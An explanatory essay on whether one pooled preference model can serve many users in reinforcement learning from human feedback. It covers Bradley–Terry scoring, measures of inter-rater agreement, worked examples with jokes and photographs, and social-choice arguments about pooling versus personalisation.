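# Can one preference model serve many users? Agreement and difference in human judgements of AI outputs

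## How a preference model is trained, and what it assumes about people

A preference model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's output (an answer, a summary, a joke) by how much people will like it. Developers train it on people's choices between outputs, then use its scores to train the AI system, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many engineers call it a "reward model" instead, and *WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference models at large scale, uses the two terms interchangeably.

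The choices usually come from many people, and the usual model pools them to learn one score for each output, regardless of who will read it. How well that score serves a particular user depends on how much people's preferences overlap. When people disagree about an output, the disagreement may disappear when the same person judges the same output a week later. If it lasts, a model may not be able to learn it from a realistic amount of data, and even if the model does, the user may not end up happier. Humour and entertainment are a hard test because most people expect taste to vary more there than in judgements of, say, whether a summary is accurate.

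### From comparisons to scores

Two OpenAI papers set the pattern for language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues showed hired labelers four possible continuations of a text and asked them to pick the best. The researchers had first tried asking for absolute scores, but people found it hard to give consistent fine-grained scores, and experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues moved to pairs, asking labelers to read a Reddit post and choose the better of two summaries. The released dataset contains about 65,000 such choices.

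To build the preference model, Stiennon and colleagues took a language model that could already write summaries and added a last layer that puts out a single number. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, that number is the score $r(x,y)$. At first the scores are arbitrary. Training gives them a meaning through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

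The left side is the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $y_1$ scores one point higher, and 88% when it scores two points higher. For each recorded choice, the training program computes a loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the output the labeler picked. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and about 2.3 if it was 10%. The program then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes this procedure as logistic regression on differences between scores.

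The model predicts choices only from the differences between answers' scores, so the scores have no natural zero. Adding five points to the score of every answer to a given prompt changes none of the predicted choices. A person's tendency to rate everything high or everything low cancels out in the same way.

### From scores to an assistant

In the last stage the assistant writes a summary of a new post, the preference model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the assistant's weights so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Stiennon and colleagues did not use the raw score. They subtracted a penalty for straying from the version of the assistant they had started with:

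$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the assistant now gives to the output, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the starting version gave it, and $\tau$ sets how strongly straying from the starting version is penalised. Without the penalty, the assistant can drift towards odd text unlike anything in the preference model's training data, where the preference model's scores are unreliable. People preferred the summaries of a small model trained this way to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model about ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

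Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, give the exact solution of this optimisation:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\tau}$$

In this solution, the penalty setting $\tau$ determines whether the trained assistant reproduces a split among labelers or gives nearly everyone the majority's choice. Suppose two in three labelers choose joke A over joke B. The score gap that best fits this split is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If the starting version told both jokes equally often, the trained assistant tells A twice as often as B when $\tau$ is 1, and about a thousand times as often when $\tau$ is 0.1.

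Some developers skip the separate preference model and use direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that trains the assistant directly on the recorded choices. The method substitutes the solution above into the Bradley–Terry formula, so it relies on the same assumptions, as Liu and colleagues point out. The formula is still the basis of the most common training objective for reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

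### One scoring function for everybody

The score $r(x,y)$ depends on the prompt and the output, but not on the person choosing. Liu and colleagues state the assumption that choices follow the same probability model whoever provides the label. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this as "no annotator effects", alongside the assumptions that preferences are transitive and that a single number can summarize them, and adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

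Dropping the assumption on paper takes one subscript. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives each type of person $i$ a scoring function $r_i(x,y)$ and keeps the rest of the formula:

$$P_i(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_i(x,y_1) - r_i(x,y_2)\big)$$

A pooled model fits one $r$ to choices that came from many different $r_i$. The two-to-one split in the earlier example could arise in two ways. Everyone might find the jokes about equally funny and pick A with probability two thirds, or two thirds of people might always pick A and the rest always pick B. An assistant that knew its user could please everyone in the second case but would gain nothing from that knowledge in the first. With only one choice from each person, the data look the same in both cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a general result of this kind, that pairwise choices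 alone cannot identify the hidden types among a group of labelers and that rankings of three or more outputs are necessary. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two cases in the example, but a pooled model could not represent the difference because it has only one $r$.

There is a halfway position, which lets people differ in reliability but not in taste. Several researchers whom Liu and colleagues review multiply the score gap by a number $\beta_i$ for each labeler:

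$$P_i(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,[\,r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\,]\big)$$

A careful labeler has a high $\beta_i$ and nearly always picks the better-scoring output, while a careless one has a $\beta_i$ near zero and picks almost at random. As long as every labeler's $\beta_i$ is positive, the model assumes they all have the same favourite, so picking the other joke counts as a mistake. This assumption is often sensible for questions about accuracy, but for jokes, whether people share a favourite is the question in dispute.

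Early labeling work treated both kinds of disagreement as a quality-control problem. When choosing among four options, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time (guessing would give 25%), and with their hired labelers 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving labelers detailed instructions, a shared chat room for questions and regular feedback on their performance. The labelers then matched the researchers on 77% of pairs, slightly above the 73% at which the researchers matched each other. That is a good result for quality control, since the labelers had a stated criterion to apply (how faithfully a summary conveys the post). But it is weak evidence about how far untrained users agree, because the training pulled the labelers towards a common standard.

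### What a rating is made of

To say how much of people's judgement is common property, it helps to go back from choices to ratings and split a rating into parts:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + h_i + s_j + p_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the rating that person $i$ gives to item $j$, and $\mu$ is the mean of all ratings. The rating habit $h_i$ is the person's tendency to score everything high or low. The shared appeal $s_j$ is how far the item is above or below average according to the taste people have in common. The private taste $p_{ij}$ is how far this person's view of the item consistently differs from the shared view. The noise $e_{ij}$ is whatever would change if the person rated the item again, such as the effect of mood, inattention or a slip of the finger.

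Psychologists have long used this split. ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022), in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, merge the last two terms because private taste can't be separated from noise when each person rates each item only once. Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, separated them by having about 30 people per trait rate each of 84 voices or faces twice.

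An invented example with three raters and three jokes, on a scale from 0 to 10, is small enough to do by hand.

| | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C | Rater's mean | Rating habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 | +2 |
| Ben | 7 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Cleo | 4 | 5 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Joke's mean | 7 | 6 | 2 | 5 | |
| Shared appeal | +2 | +1 | −3 | | |

The general mean is 5. Ana averages 7, so her habit is +2. Joke A also averages 7, so its shared appeal is +2. We would therefore expect Ana to give joke A a 9 (5 + 2 + 2). She gives it a 10, which leaves +1 for private taste and noise. We would expect her to give joke B an 8, but she gives it a 7, which leaves −1. Cleo's leftovers are −1 for joke A and +1 for joke B. Every other leftover is zero.

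Ana and Cleo look far apart on joke A, at 10 against 4. Four of those six points are habit. Now ask them to choose between jokes instead. The difference between one person's ratings of items $j$ and $k$ is

$$y_{ij} - y_{ik} = (s_j - s_k) + (p_{ij} - p_{ik}) + (e_{ij} - e_{ik})$$

and both $\mu$ and $h_i$ have dropped out. Ana puts A three points above B: one point from shared appeal and two from her leftovers. Cleo puts A one point below B: the same one point of shared appeal, minus two. Of the nine choices that three people can make among three jokes, Cleo's choice of B over A is the only one that departs from the common order. A pooled model fitted to these choices would score A above B, and an assistant trained hard against that score would tell Cleo joke A.

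Since habits cancel, a preference model that learns from comparisons never has to deal with them. What matters to it is how large the variation in shared appeal is beside everything else that can tip a choice:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_e}$$

Each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one part, with $s$ for shared appeal, $p$ for private taste and $e$ for noise. If $\rho$ is near 1, one scoring function captures nearly all the variance. A low $\rho$ is ambiguous because private taste and noise both lower it, and a personal model could learn only the private taste.

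Only a tendency that applies equally to every output cancels in this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a labeler who prefers longer answers because they appear more helpful. This preference still affects comparisons. It counts as private taste if only one labeler has it, but if most do, it counts as shared appeal and the assistant learns to be long-winded.

### Measures of agreement

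Researchers rarely report $\rho$ under that name. They report one of several coefficients, which can give very different numbers for the same ratings.

The pairwise correlation is the most direct measure. It is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same items, averaged over all pairs of people. In the table, the correlations are 0.94 for Ana and Ben, 0.76 for Ana and Cleo, and 0.93 for Ben and Cleo, which average 0.88. A correlation uses the difference between each rating and that person's own mean, so habits don't affect it. With enough items and raters, it estimates $\rho$.

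An intraclass correlation is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from differences between the items. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, list ten forms of it. The main division is between consistency and absolute agreement. Two raters are perfectly consistent if one always gives the other's score plus a constant, and they agree absolutely only if that constant is zero. For the joke table, the standard variance estimates are 6.67 for shared appeal, 3.67 for habits and 1 for the leftovers. Consistency is therefore 6.67 / (6.67 + 1), or 0.87. Absolute agreement also counts habits in the denominator, so it is 6.67 / (6.67 + 3.67 + 1), or 0.59. Consistency is the relevant form for a model trained on comparisons, and it is the same ratio as $\rho$.

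Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between ratings of the same item and $D_e$ is the disagreement that chance would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. For numerical ratings, disagreement means the squared difference. Two ratings of the same joke in the table differ by 9.33 on average, after squaring, and any two of the nine ratings differ by 17.5, so alpha is 1 − 9.33/17.5, or 0.47. That is about half the pairwise correlation, and habits are the reason. Hughes (2021), in *krippendorffsalpha*, shows that alpha in this form equals an intraclass correlation from a model with no term for the rater, so a generous rater and a harsh one count as disagreeing even when they rank every item alike.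 Subtract each rater's own mean first and alpha rises to 0.88.

Alpha also corrects for chance agreement, which can make raw percentages look impressive. In one of Krippendorff's worked examples, two observers sort ten items into two classes and agree on six of them. Alpha is only 0.095, because 14 of the 20 labels fall in the same class and chance alone would produce agreement on more than half the items. When people choose between two outputs shown in random order, each position should be chosen about half the time, so alpha is roughly twice the rate of agreement, minus one. Stiennon and colleagues' researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, which corresponds to an alpha of about 0.46.

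The same ratings can show low or high agreement depending on the coefficient used. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2018), in *On the Usefulness of Interrater Reliability Coefficients*, calculated 20 coefficients for four datasets. For an artificial dataset in which four raters judge the credibility of 20 videotaped testimonies, alpha was 0.10, the consistency form of the intraclass correlation was 0.16, the average pairwise correlation was 0.24, and Finn's coefficient, a less common measure, was 0.92.

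All these figures also depend on which items the raters saw. Koo and Li warn that a low intraclass correlation can come from too little variety among the items. Removing joke C, which nobody liked, from the table lowers consistency from 0.87 to about zero (−0.09), even though no rating has changed. This happens because A and B are close in shared appeal, so Cleo's preference now affects the result as much as anything else does. Agreement measured on jokes that range from dreadful to excellent is therefore a poor guide to agreement on choices between two good jokes. Preference data for assistants are often closer to the second case, because both outputs tend to come from the same model. Ziegler and colleagues noted that similar pairs played a large role in their training and had no clear right answer.

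To find out how much of the remainder is private taste, researchers have people rate the same items twice. The correlation between a person's first and second ratings is the retest reliability. In terms of the decomposition it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_s + \sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_e}$$

so the gap between it and the pairwise correlation reflects private taste. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, had students rate photographs of strangers twice in one session. On how masculine a face looked, people agreed with each other (0.79) nearly as well as with themselves (0.87). On how dominant it looked, they agreed with each other at 0.37 and with themselves at 0.62.

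### One rater and a panel of raters

Every figure so far describes single raters. Many published figures describe the average of a panel instead, and those are higher, often by a great deal. Averaging over $k$ people leaves shared appeal alone and divides private taste and noise by $k$:

$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + (\sigma^2_p + \sigma^2_e)/k} = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

For the joke table, $\rho$ is 0.87 and the average of the three raters has a reliability of 0.95. The gap is larger when people hardly agree. With a pairwise correlation of 0.10, the average of 80 raters has a reliability of 0.90. Kramer and colleagues complain that face researchers routinely report this reliability, usually under the name Cronbach's alpha, as if it showed that people agree. In their own study, they asked ten students how much each stranger in the photographs resembled the student's own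 mother or father, a question on which the students had no reason to agree. The pairwise correlation was 0.08, but the reliability of the ten students' average was 0.48.

Averaging several raters' scores also raises measured reliability in evaluations of AI outputs. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions*, three raters judged chatbots' answers to questions that patients ask after spinal surgery. For the relevance of an answer, the intraclass correlation was 0.15 for one rater and 0.35 for the average of three. For overall quality, it was 0.52 and 0.77. By Koo and Li's rule of thumb, 0.52 is "moderate" reliability and 0.77 is "good", although the raters' agreement with one another is the same in both cases.

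The panel figure shows whether the pooled scores are a stable estimate of average taste. With enough labelers, they will be stable for almost any question on which people agree even slightly. How well that average predicts a single user's choices depends on the one-rater figure, which also limits how often a pooled model can be right.

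## The case that one model can serve everyone

Most developers pool their labelers' choices by default, and few researchers argue for pooling at length. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a typical case, InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, had them rank four to nine answers to each prompt, and trained one preference model on the rankings from about 33,000 prompts. To check whether the model had learned more than its own labelers' tastes, the researchers split the labelers into five groups, trained models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by the group left out. Most of what the models learned from some labelers therefore carried over to others, although OpenAI had picked all the labelers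 with the same screening test and given them the same instructions.

*WorldPM* aims for "a unified representation of human preferences" that a large enough model could learn from enough data. Alibaba's Qwen team trained models on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, and treated the answer with more net votes as the preferred one.

The argument for pooling users' judgements has four parts. People share a dislike of plainly bad outputs, much of their disagreement is noise, a user's prompt already shows much of what they want, and many users together supply far more data than any one user can.

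### Shared dislikes

Hardly anyone wants an answer that is wrong, unfinished or off topic. The Qwen team tested its models on pairs in which one answer had such a flaw, and the loss fell steadily as the training data grew, for both small and large models. Voters on a mathematics forum evidently also share some standards with people who talk to chatbots about all kinds of subjects. In a smaller comparison with 800,000 pairs per forum, a model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board predicted 62.9% of people's choices on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots' answers. A model trained on all of StackExchange predicted 62.8%.

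But 63% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give, and training on fifteen million votes improved the models much less at this kind of judgement than at spotting flaws. On tests of subjective preference, the loss soon levelled off or even rose as the training data grew. The Qwen team suspects a clash over style, since its models relied less and less on length and formatting as they trained, while many raters like long, heavily formatted answers. Adjusting for style made the largest model look better than the medium-sized one on most of these tests, but extra training data still brought no improvement.

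Untrained members of the public can agree quite well even on delicate matters. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because the ideal behaviour might be subjective. A reasoning model ranked the same answers by applying OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The written rules may not fully explain the agreement, because the reasoning model had already trained on data about human preferences. OpenAI still expects that no single set of behaviours will ever suit everyone, and offers personalisation for that reason.

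### Disagreement as noise

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and signal when it arises because a task draws on people's own beliefs and experiences. A pooled model loses nothing by ignoring noise, because errors in opposite directions cancel out over many choices and no personal model could have predicted them.

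Some evidence from labeling work fits this view. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest pairs of summaries and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of pairs after discussion. The majority vote of three labelers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, against 72% for a single labeler. People also disagree with their own earlier choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and made the same choice only 68% of the time.

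The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because people can give up a preference during a discussion as well as correct a misreading. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces many disagreements between labelers to sensible causes, such as how an answer is organised, how much expertise it assumes, and personal taste. It also points out that the public version of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset that the Qwen team used too, leaves out the examples on which raters disagreed most. Cleaning data this way removes differences in taste along with noise, which makes people look more alike than they are.

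### What the prompt gives away

A pooled model can still treat users differently, because its score depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for a pun to tell a six-year-old has ruled out most jokes a pooled model might get wrong. OpenAI relied on this when it told InstructGPT's labelers to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted and to skip prompts that were too unclear. Prompts can also hint at preferences that users didn't mean to convey. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *PRISM-X* that different kinds of people tend to ask different kinds of questions, so a model trained on pooled choices can learn what the people who ask a certain question tend to like. This may help explain why, in their trial, personal tuning gained little over pooled tuning.

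Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, give the idea a mathematical form. They treat a prompt as a partial description of what the user intends, and call the missing information context. The best answer to a medical question may depend, for example, on whether the person asking is a doctor. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference in value between two answers for this user and $\hat\Delta$ the model's estimate of it. If the true context is $c$ and the model guesses $\hat c$, then

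$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term on the right is the error the model would make even if it knew the context. The second is the extra error from guessing the context wrongly. If the model judges well once it knows the context, the only remaining problem is finding out the context, which the user can often provide by adding a sentence to the prompt. On this account, one scoring function is enough for both doctors and patients, as long as they say which they are.

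Experiments can measure how much disagreement comes from missing context. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined 3,580 queries from five datasets used to test language models. About 76% were open-ended, and three language models all classified 1,881 of them as needing more context. The researchers used language models to write follow-up questions and answers for these queries. For "Is coffee good for you?", a follow-up question and answer might establish that the user has high blood pressure. Three people then judged each pair of responses to a query, either with this context or without it.

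Without context, between 66% and 71% of judgements matched the majority view. Context raised this by about 3 to 9 percentage points, and only the largest rise was statistically significant. The starting level is less impressive than it sounds, because whenever three judges each pick a side, at least two of them must agree. Prompts do leave a lot unsaid, but adding context removed only a modest part of the disagreement. The method also works only for context that users can put into words, such as a profession or a medical condition, and not for preferences they can't explain, such as why they don't find a joke funny.

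### More data than one user can give

The practical argument for pooling is that it provides more data. One ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, and 40 contractors can produce rankings for months. A user who occasionally clicks on the better of two answers will never provide nearly that many. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected just one label per pair so that their budget would cover as many pairs as possible. They found that leaving out labelers who often disagreed with others did not improve the preference model, which suggests that even unreliable labelers' choices contained some information about shared taste.

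Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, provide the strongest recent evidence that this advantage is hard to beat. They used two datasets that record who made each choice: PRISM, with 1,500 people from 75 countries, and Community Alignment, with 15,000 people from five countries. They gave user $u$ the scoring function

$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top (v + d_u)$$

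Here $e(x,y)$ is a long list of numbers that an existing preference model uses to represent the prompt and answer. The weights $v$ are the same for everyone, and $d_u$ is how much user $u$'s weights differ from $v$. Setting every $d_u$ to zero gives a pooled model, so the resulting change in accuracy shows how much the personal part contributes.

On Community Alignment, removing each user's personal departure from the shared weights changed accuracy on new pairs by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers also found no gain from it among the 37 users who had each supplied at least 250 choices. The shared weights improved on the existing preference model by about 3 points, and the improvement was just as large for 60 people whose choices were not used in training. When the researchers fitted a personal departure to five choices from each of these 60 people, accuracy fell by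 1.2 points. With 50 choices, accuracy was still no better than with the shared weights alone.

A method that cannot detect personal taste would give the same result, so the researchers tested whether theirs could. They altered the PRISM data so that two groups of users had opposite preferences on one feature, and the method then predicted 83% of choices correctly, up from 54%. They also tested LoRe, an earlier method for personal models, which predicted 99.5% of its training choices but only 61% of new ones because it had memorised users' past choices.

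However, the planted preferences were strong and simple, and real ones may be weaker or more complex. Even in an artificial population where every user had a distinct taste, the method matched only about half of the users to their own taste. So Eldagla and colleagues do not claim that individual preferences are absent from the data. Their result supports the narrower claim, most important to developers, that this kind of personal model predicts no better than pooling when it has a few hundred choices per person or fewer.

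### What a correlation buys

We can use the pairwise correlation to estimate how often a pooled model could be right if it learned shared taste perfectly. We write this correlation as $r$, which is a single number, unlike the scoring function $r(x,y)$. We leave out rating habits, since they cancel in comparisons, and scale the ratings so that their remaining variance is 1. Shared appeal then has variance $r$, and private taste and noise together have variance $1-r$.

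If one rater's reliability is $r$, the reliability of the average of $n$ raters is $R_n = nr/(1+(n-1)r)$. With $r = 0.25$ and 25 raters, it is 6.25/7, or about 0.89.

Now take one person and two items. The difference between the person's ratings is the difference in shared appeal, which has variance $2r$, plus a difference in private taste and noise, which has variance $2(1-r)$. A perfect pooled model knows the difference in shared appeal and nothing else. It predicts that the person will pick the item with more shared appeal, and it is right whenever the two differences have the same sign. Their correlation is

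$$\frac{2r}{\sqrt{2r}\,\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{r}$$

Suppose that shared appeal, private taste and noise all follow normal distributions. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation $c$ behave like the shadows that one randomly pointing arrow casts on two lines, where the angle between the lines has cosine $c$. The shadows point opposite ways with probability $\arccos(c)/\pi$. Subtracting that from 1 gives the probability that the signs match:

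$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin(c)}{\pi}$$

For the perfect pooled model, $c = \sqrt{r}$, so $c$ is 0.5 when $r$ is 0.25. The angle is then 60 degrees and the signs differ a third of the time, so the model predicts about 66.7% of choices correctly.

The same formula applies to other ways of predicting someone's choice. If the predictor is another person's choice, $c = r$. If it is the average of $n$ other people's choices, $c = \sqrt{r R_n}$. A perfect personal model accounts for both shared appeal and private taste, so its $c$ is the square root of the retest reliability. The table assumes a pairwise correlation of 0.25 and a retest reliability of 0.6.

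| Basis for predicting a person's choice | $c$ | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 0.25 | 58.0% |
| Average of 5 other people | 0.40 | 62.9% |
| Average of 25 other people | 0.47 | 65.7% |
| Perfect pooled model | 0.50 | 66.7% |
| The person's own earlier ratings of both items | 0.60 | 70.5% |
| Perfect personal model | 0.77 | 78.2% |

These numbers give some support to pooling. Although two people agree on only 58% of pairs, the perfect pooled model improves on guessing by about three fifths as much as the perfect personal model does. With just 25 raters, a pooled model comes within a point of the perfect pooled model. A person's own earlier ratings predict their judgements better than the crowd's ratings do, but nobody has rated a joke that an assistant has just written. A personal model has to infer the user's taste from their reactions to other jokes.

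The formula also suggests that pooled models have room to improve before differences in personal taste limit their accuracy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of pairs, which corresponds to a pairwise correlation of about 0.65 and a maximum accuracy of about 80% for a pooled model. The actual models reached about 70% on labelers they had not trained on. The estimate is rough because it assumes normal distributions and labelers who followed common instructions, but it implies that a good part of the models' error came from learning shared taste imperfectly, which better pooled training could in principle correct.

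However, pooling more data cannot raise accuracy above the limit. With a correlation of 0.25, a pooled model that has learned shared taste perfectly still gets one choice in three wrong.

### The beauty of 900 photographs

Brielmann and Pelli (2019), in *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, collected data that show how far a reliable average can be from an individual's view. They asked 757 people online to rate photographs of animals, objects, people and scenes for beauty on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person rated one of four sets of 225 photographs (900 in total), and between 104 and 368 people rated each photograph.

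When the researchers split the raters into two random halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976, but the average correlation between one person's ratings and another's was about 0.40. The high figure mostly reflects the number of raters and does not show that beauty is nearly objective. With a pairwise correlation of 0.40, the formula for $R_n$ predicts that averages over half of each group will correlate at 0.97 to 0.99.

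The lower figure, a correlation of 0.40, is the relevant one for an individual. It means that a perfect pooled model would predict 71.8% of a person's choices between two photographs drawn at random from the collection. The smallest group, 104 raters, is enough for 71.6%, so more raters would add at most 0.2 percentage points. As with the jokes, a pooled model would do worse on items of similar appeal, and these photographs varied widely, with average ratings from 1.0 to 6.83.

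Some of the remaining errors are noise, but apparently not most. In a follow-up, 59 people rated 45 of the photographs twice, and their first and second ratings correlated at roughly 0.88. A perfect personal model would therefore predict about 89% of choices by the formula above. This probably overestimates how well a model could predict choices from lasting taste, since people gave both ratings in one session and may have remembered the first.

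Brielmann and Pelli attribute 19% of the variance to shared taste and 58% to private taste. They got these shares by squaring correlations, which understates shared taste. The squared correlation between two people measures how well one person's ratings predict the other's, and both sets of ratings contain private taste and noise. The share of variance that the two people have in common is the correlation itself, about 40%. Another of Brielmann and Pelli's results confirms this. The photographs' average ratings explain 36% of the variance in single ratings and rating habits explain 14%, so without habits the photographs' share is 36/86, or 42%. With shared taste at 40%, private taste accounts for about 48% of the variance and noise for 12%. Private taste is then somewhat larger than shared taste, which is enough to make an almost perfectly reliable average wrong about more than a quarter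 of one person's choices.

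## The case that averaging serves many people badly

Critics of pooling object that its errors fall more heavily on some people than on others. A pooled model that mispredicts a quarter of all choices may mispredict a tenth of one person's choices and half of another's. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a single score serves an imaginary average user who closely resembles nobody. If 60% of labelers like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, an assistant trained on their pooled choices will learn to be direct. A person can also be in the minority on several matters at once. If 60% of users share the majority preference on each of formality, detail and style, and the three preferences are unrelated, only 22% of users are in the majority on all three.

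A second complaint, which Gârbacea calls "preference mediocrity", is that pooling produces compromises that fully satisfy no one. The two complaints describe opposite failures, since a model that ignores the minority has not compromised with it. The same group of users can produce either outcome, depending on how consistently they choose.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose an assistant can give a technical, a medium or a plain answer to a question, and that users come in two kinds.

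| | Technical | Medium | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to 60% of users | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Worth to 40% of users | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Average worth | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The medium answer has the highest average, although it is nobody's favourite. With information about which kind of user it was serving, an assistant could give everyone an answer worth 3.

Now suppose the developer sees only choices between pairs of answers, and everyone always picks the one they like better. The technical answer beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, so a pooled model scores it highest. The minority then gets an answer worth nothing to them, and the average falls from 2.0 to 1.8.

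If people choose with Bradley–Terry noise instead, the order flips. A user in the majority values the technical answer one point above the medium one and picks it 73.1% of the time. A user in the minority values it two points below and picks it 11.9% of the time. The share of all choices that go to the technical answer is

$$0.6 \times 0.731 + 0.4 \times 0.119 = 0.486$$

The medium answer now narrowly beats the technical answer and beats the plain answer with 63.6%, so a pooled model scores it highest. The minority is outnumbered, but it cares twice as much as the majority about the choice between the medium and technical answers, and so chooses consistently enough to outweigh the majority. A change in how consistently people choose could reverse this result. If they chose as consistently as they would with every gap doubled, 53.6% would pick the technical answer over the medium one, and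 the pooled model would again score the technical answer highest.

### What votes reveal about strength of preference

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, explain why noise in people's choices helps reveal how strong their preferences are. Someone who always picks the answer they prefer produces the same data whether they care a lot or hardly at all. When choices are noisy, people pick their preferred answer more often if the preference is stronger, so the percentages in a large set of votes contain some information about strength.

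Vote shares contain less information about strong preferences than about weak ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raising the gap between two answers' scores from zero to one point adds 23 percentage points to the favourite's share, while raising it from four points to five adds only one. Because the effect shrinks in this way, vote shares cannot reliably show which answer has the higher average worth, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that treats preference training as a voting problem.

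For example, suppose one user in five finds answer A five points better than answer B, while the other four find it one point worse. A is better on average by 0.2 points, yet it gets only 41% of the votes. It would also get 41% if every user found it about 0.35 points worse. The developer should favour A in the first case and B in the second, but more votes would not distinguish the two cases. Many developers also keep only the majority's choice when a pair has several labels, as Halpern and colleagues note, which discards even the percentages before training.

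Gölz and colleagues measure the possible damage by what they call distortion: the best average worth that any single assistant could achieve, divided by the average worth that the trained assistant does achieve. They put worth on a scale from 0 to 1 and let $\beta$ say how consistently people choose, as in the formula for careful and careless labelers, but with the same $\beta$ for everyone. If each user contributes one choice, then for every training method there is some population on which distortion is at least about

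$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This limit is 1.08 when $\beta$ is 1, 1.66 when it is 3 and 5.0 when it is 10. Nash learning from human feedback matches the limit. It searches for an assistant whose answers would not lose a vote to any other assistant's, and it does so without using a single score. Standard training with one preference model does worse. When $\beta$ is large, its worst case is at least about twice the limit, and it can grow exponentially with $\beta$ if training also penalises the assistant for moving away from its starting version.

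These are worst cases over every possible population. The three-answer example has a $\beta$ of 3, where the limit is 1.66, but with Bradley–Terry noise the pooled model picks the best single answer and loses nothing by this measure. Distortion also compares the assistant only with other assistants that treat everyone alike, so it leaves out what users would gain from separate answers.

### Why pooled scores reward the inoffensive answer

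If a Bradley–Terry model has unlimited data and can assign any score to each answer, it ranks answers by how often each would beat a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues trace this result to ranking theory from around 1929 and identify the rule as the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting method. The Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

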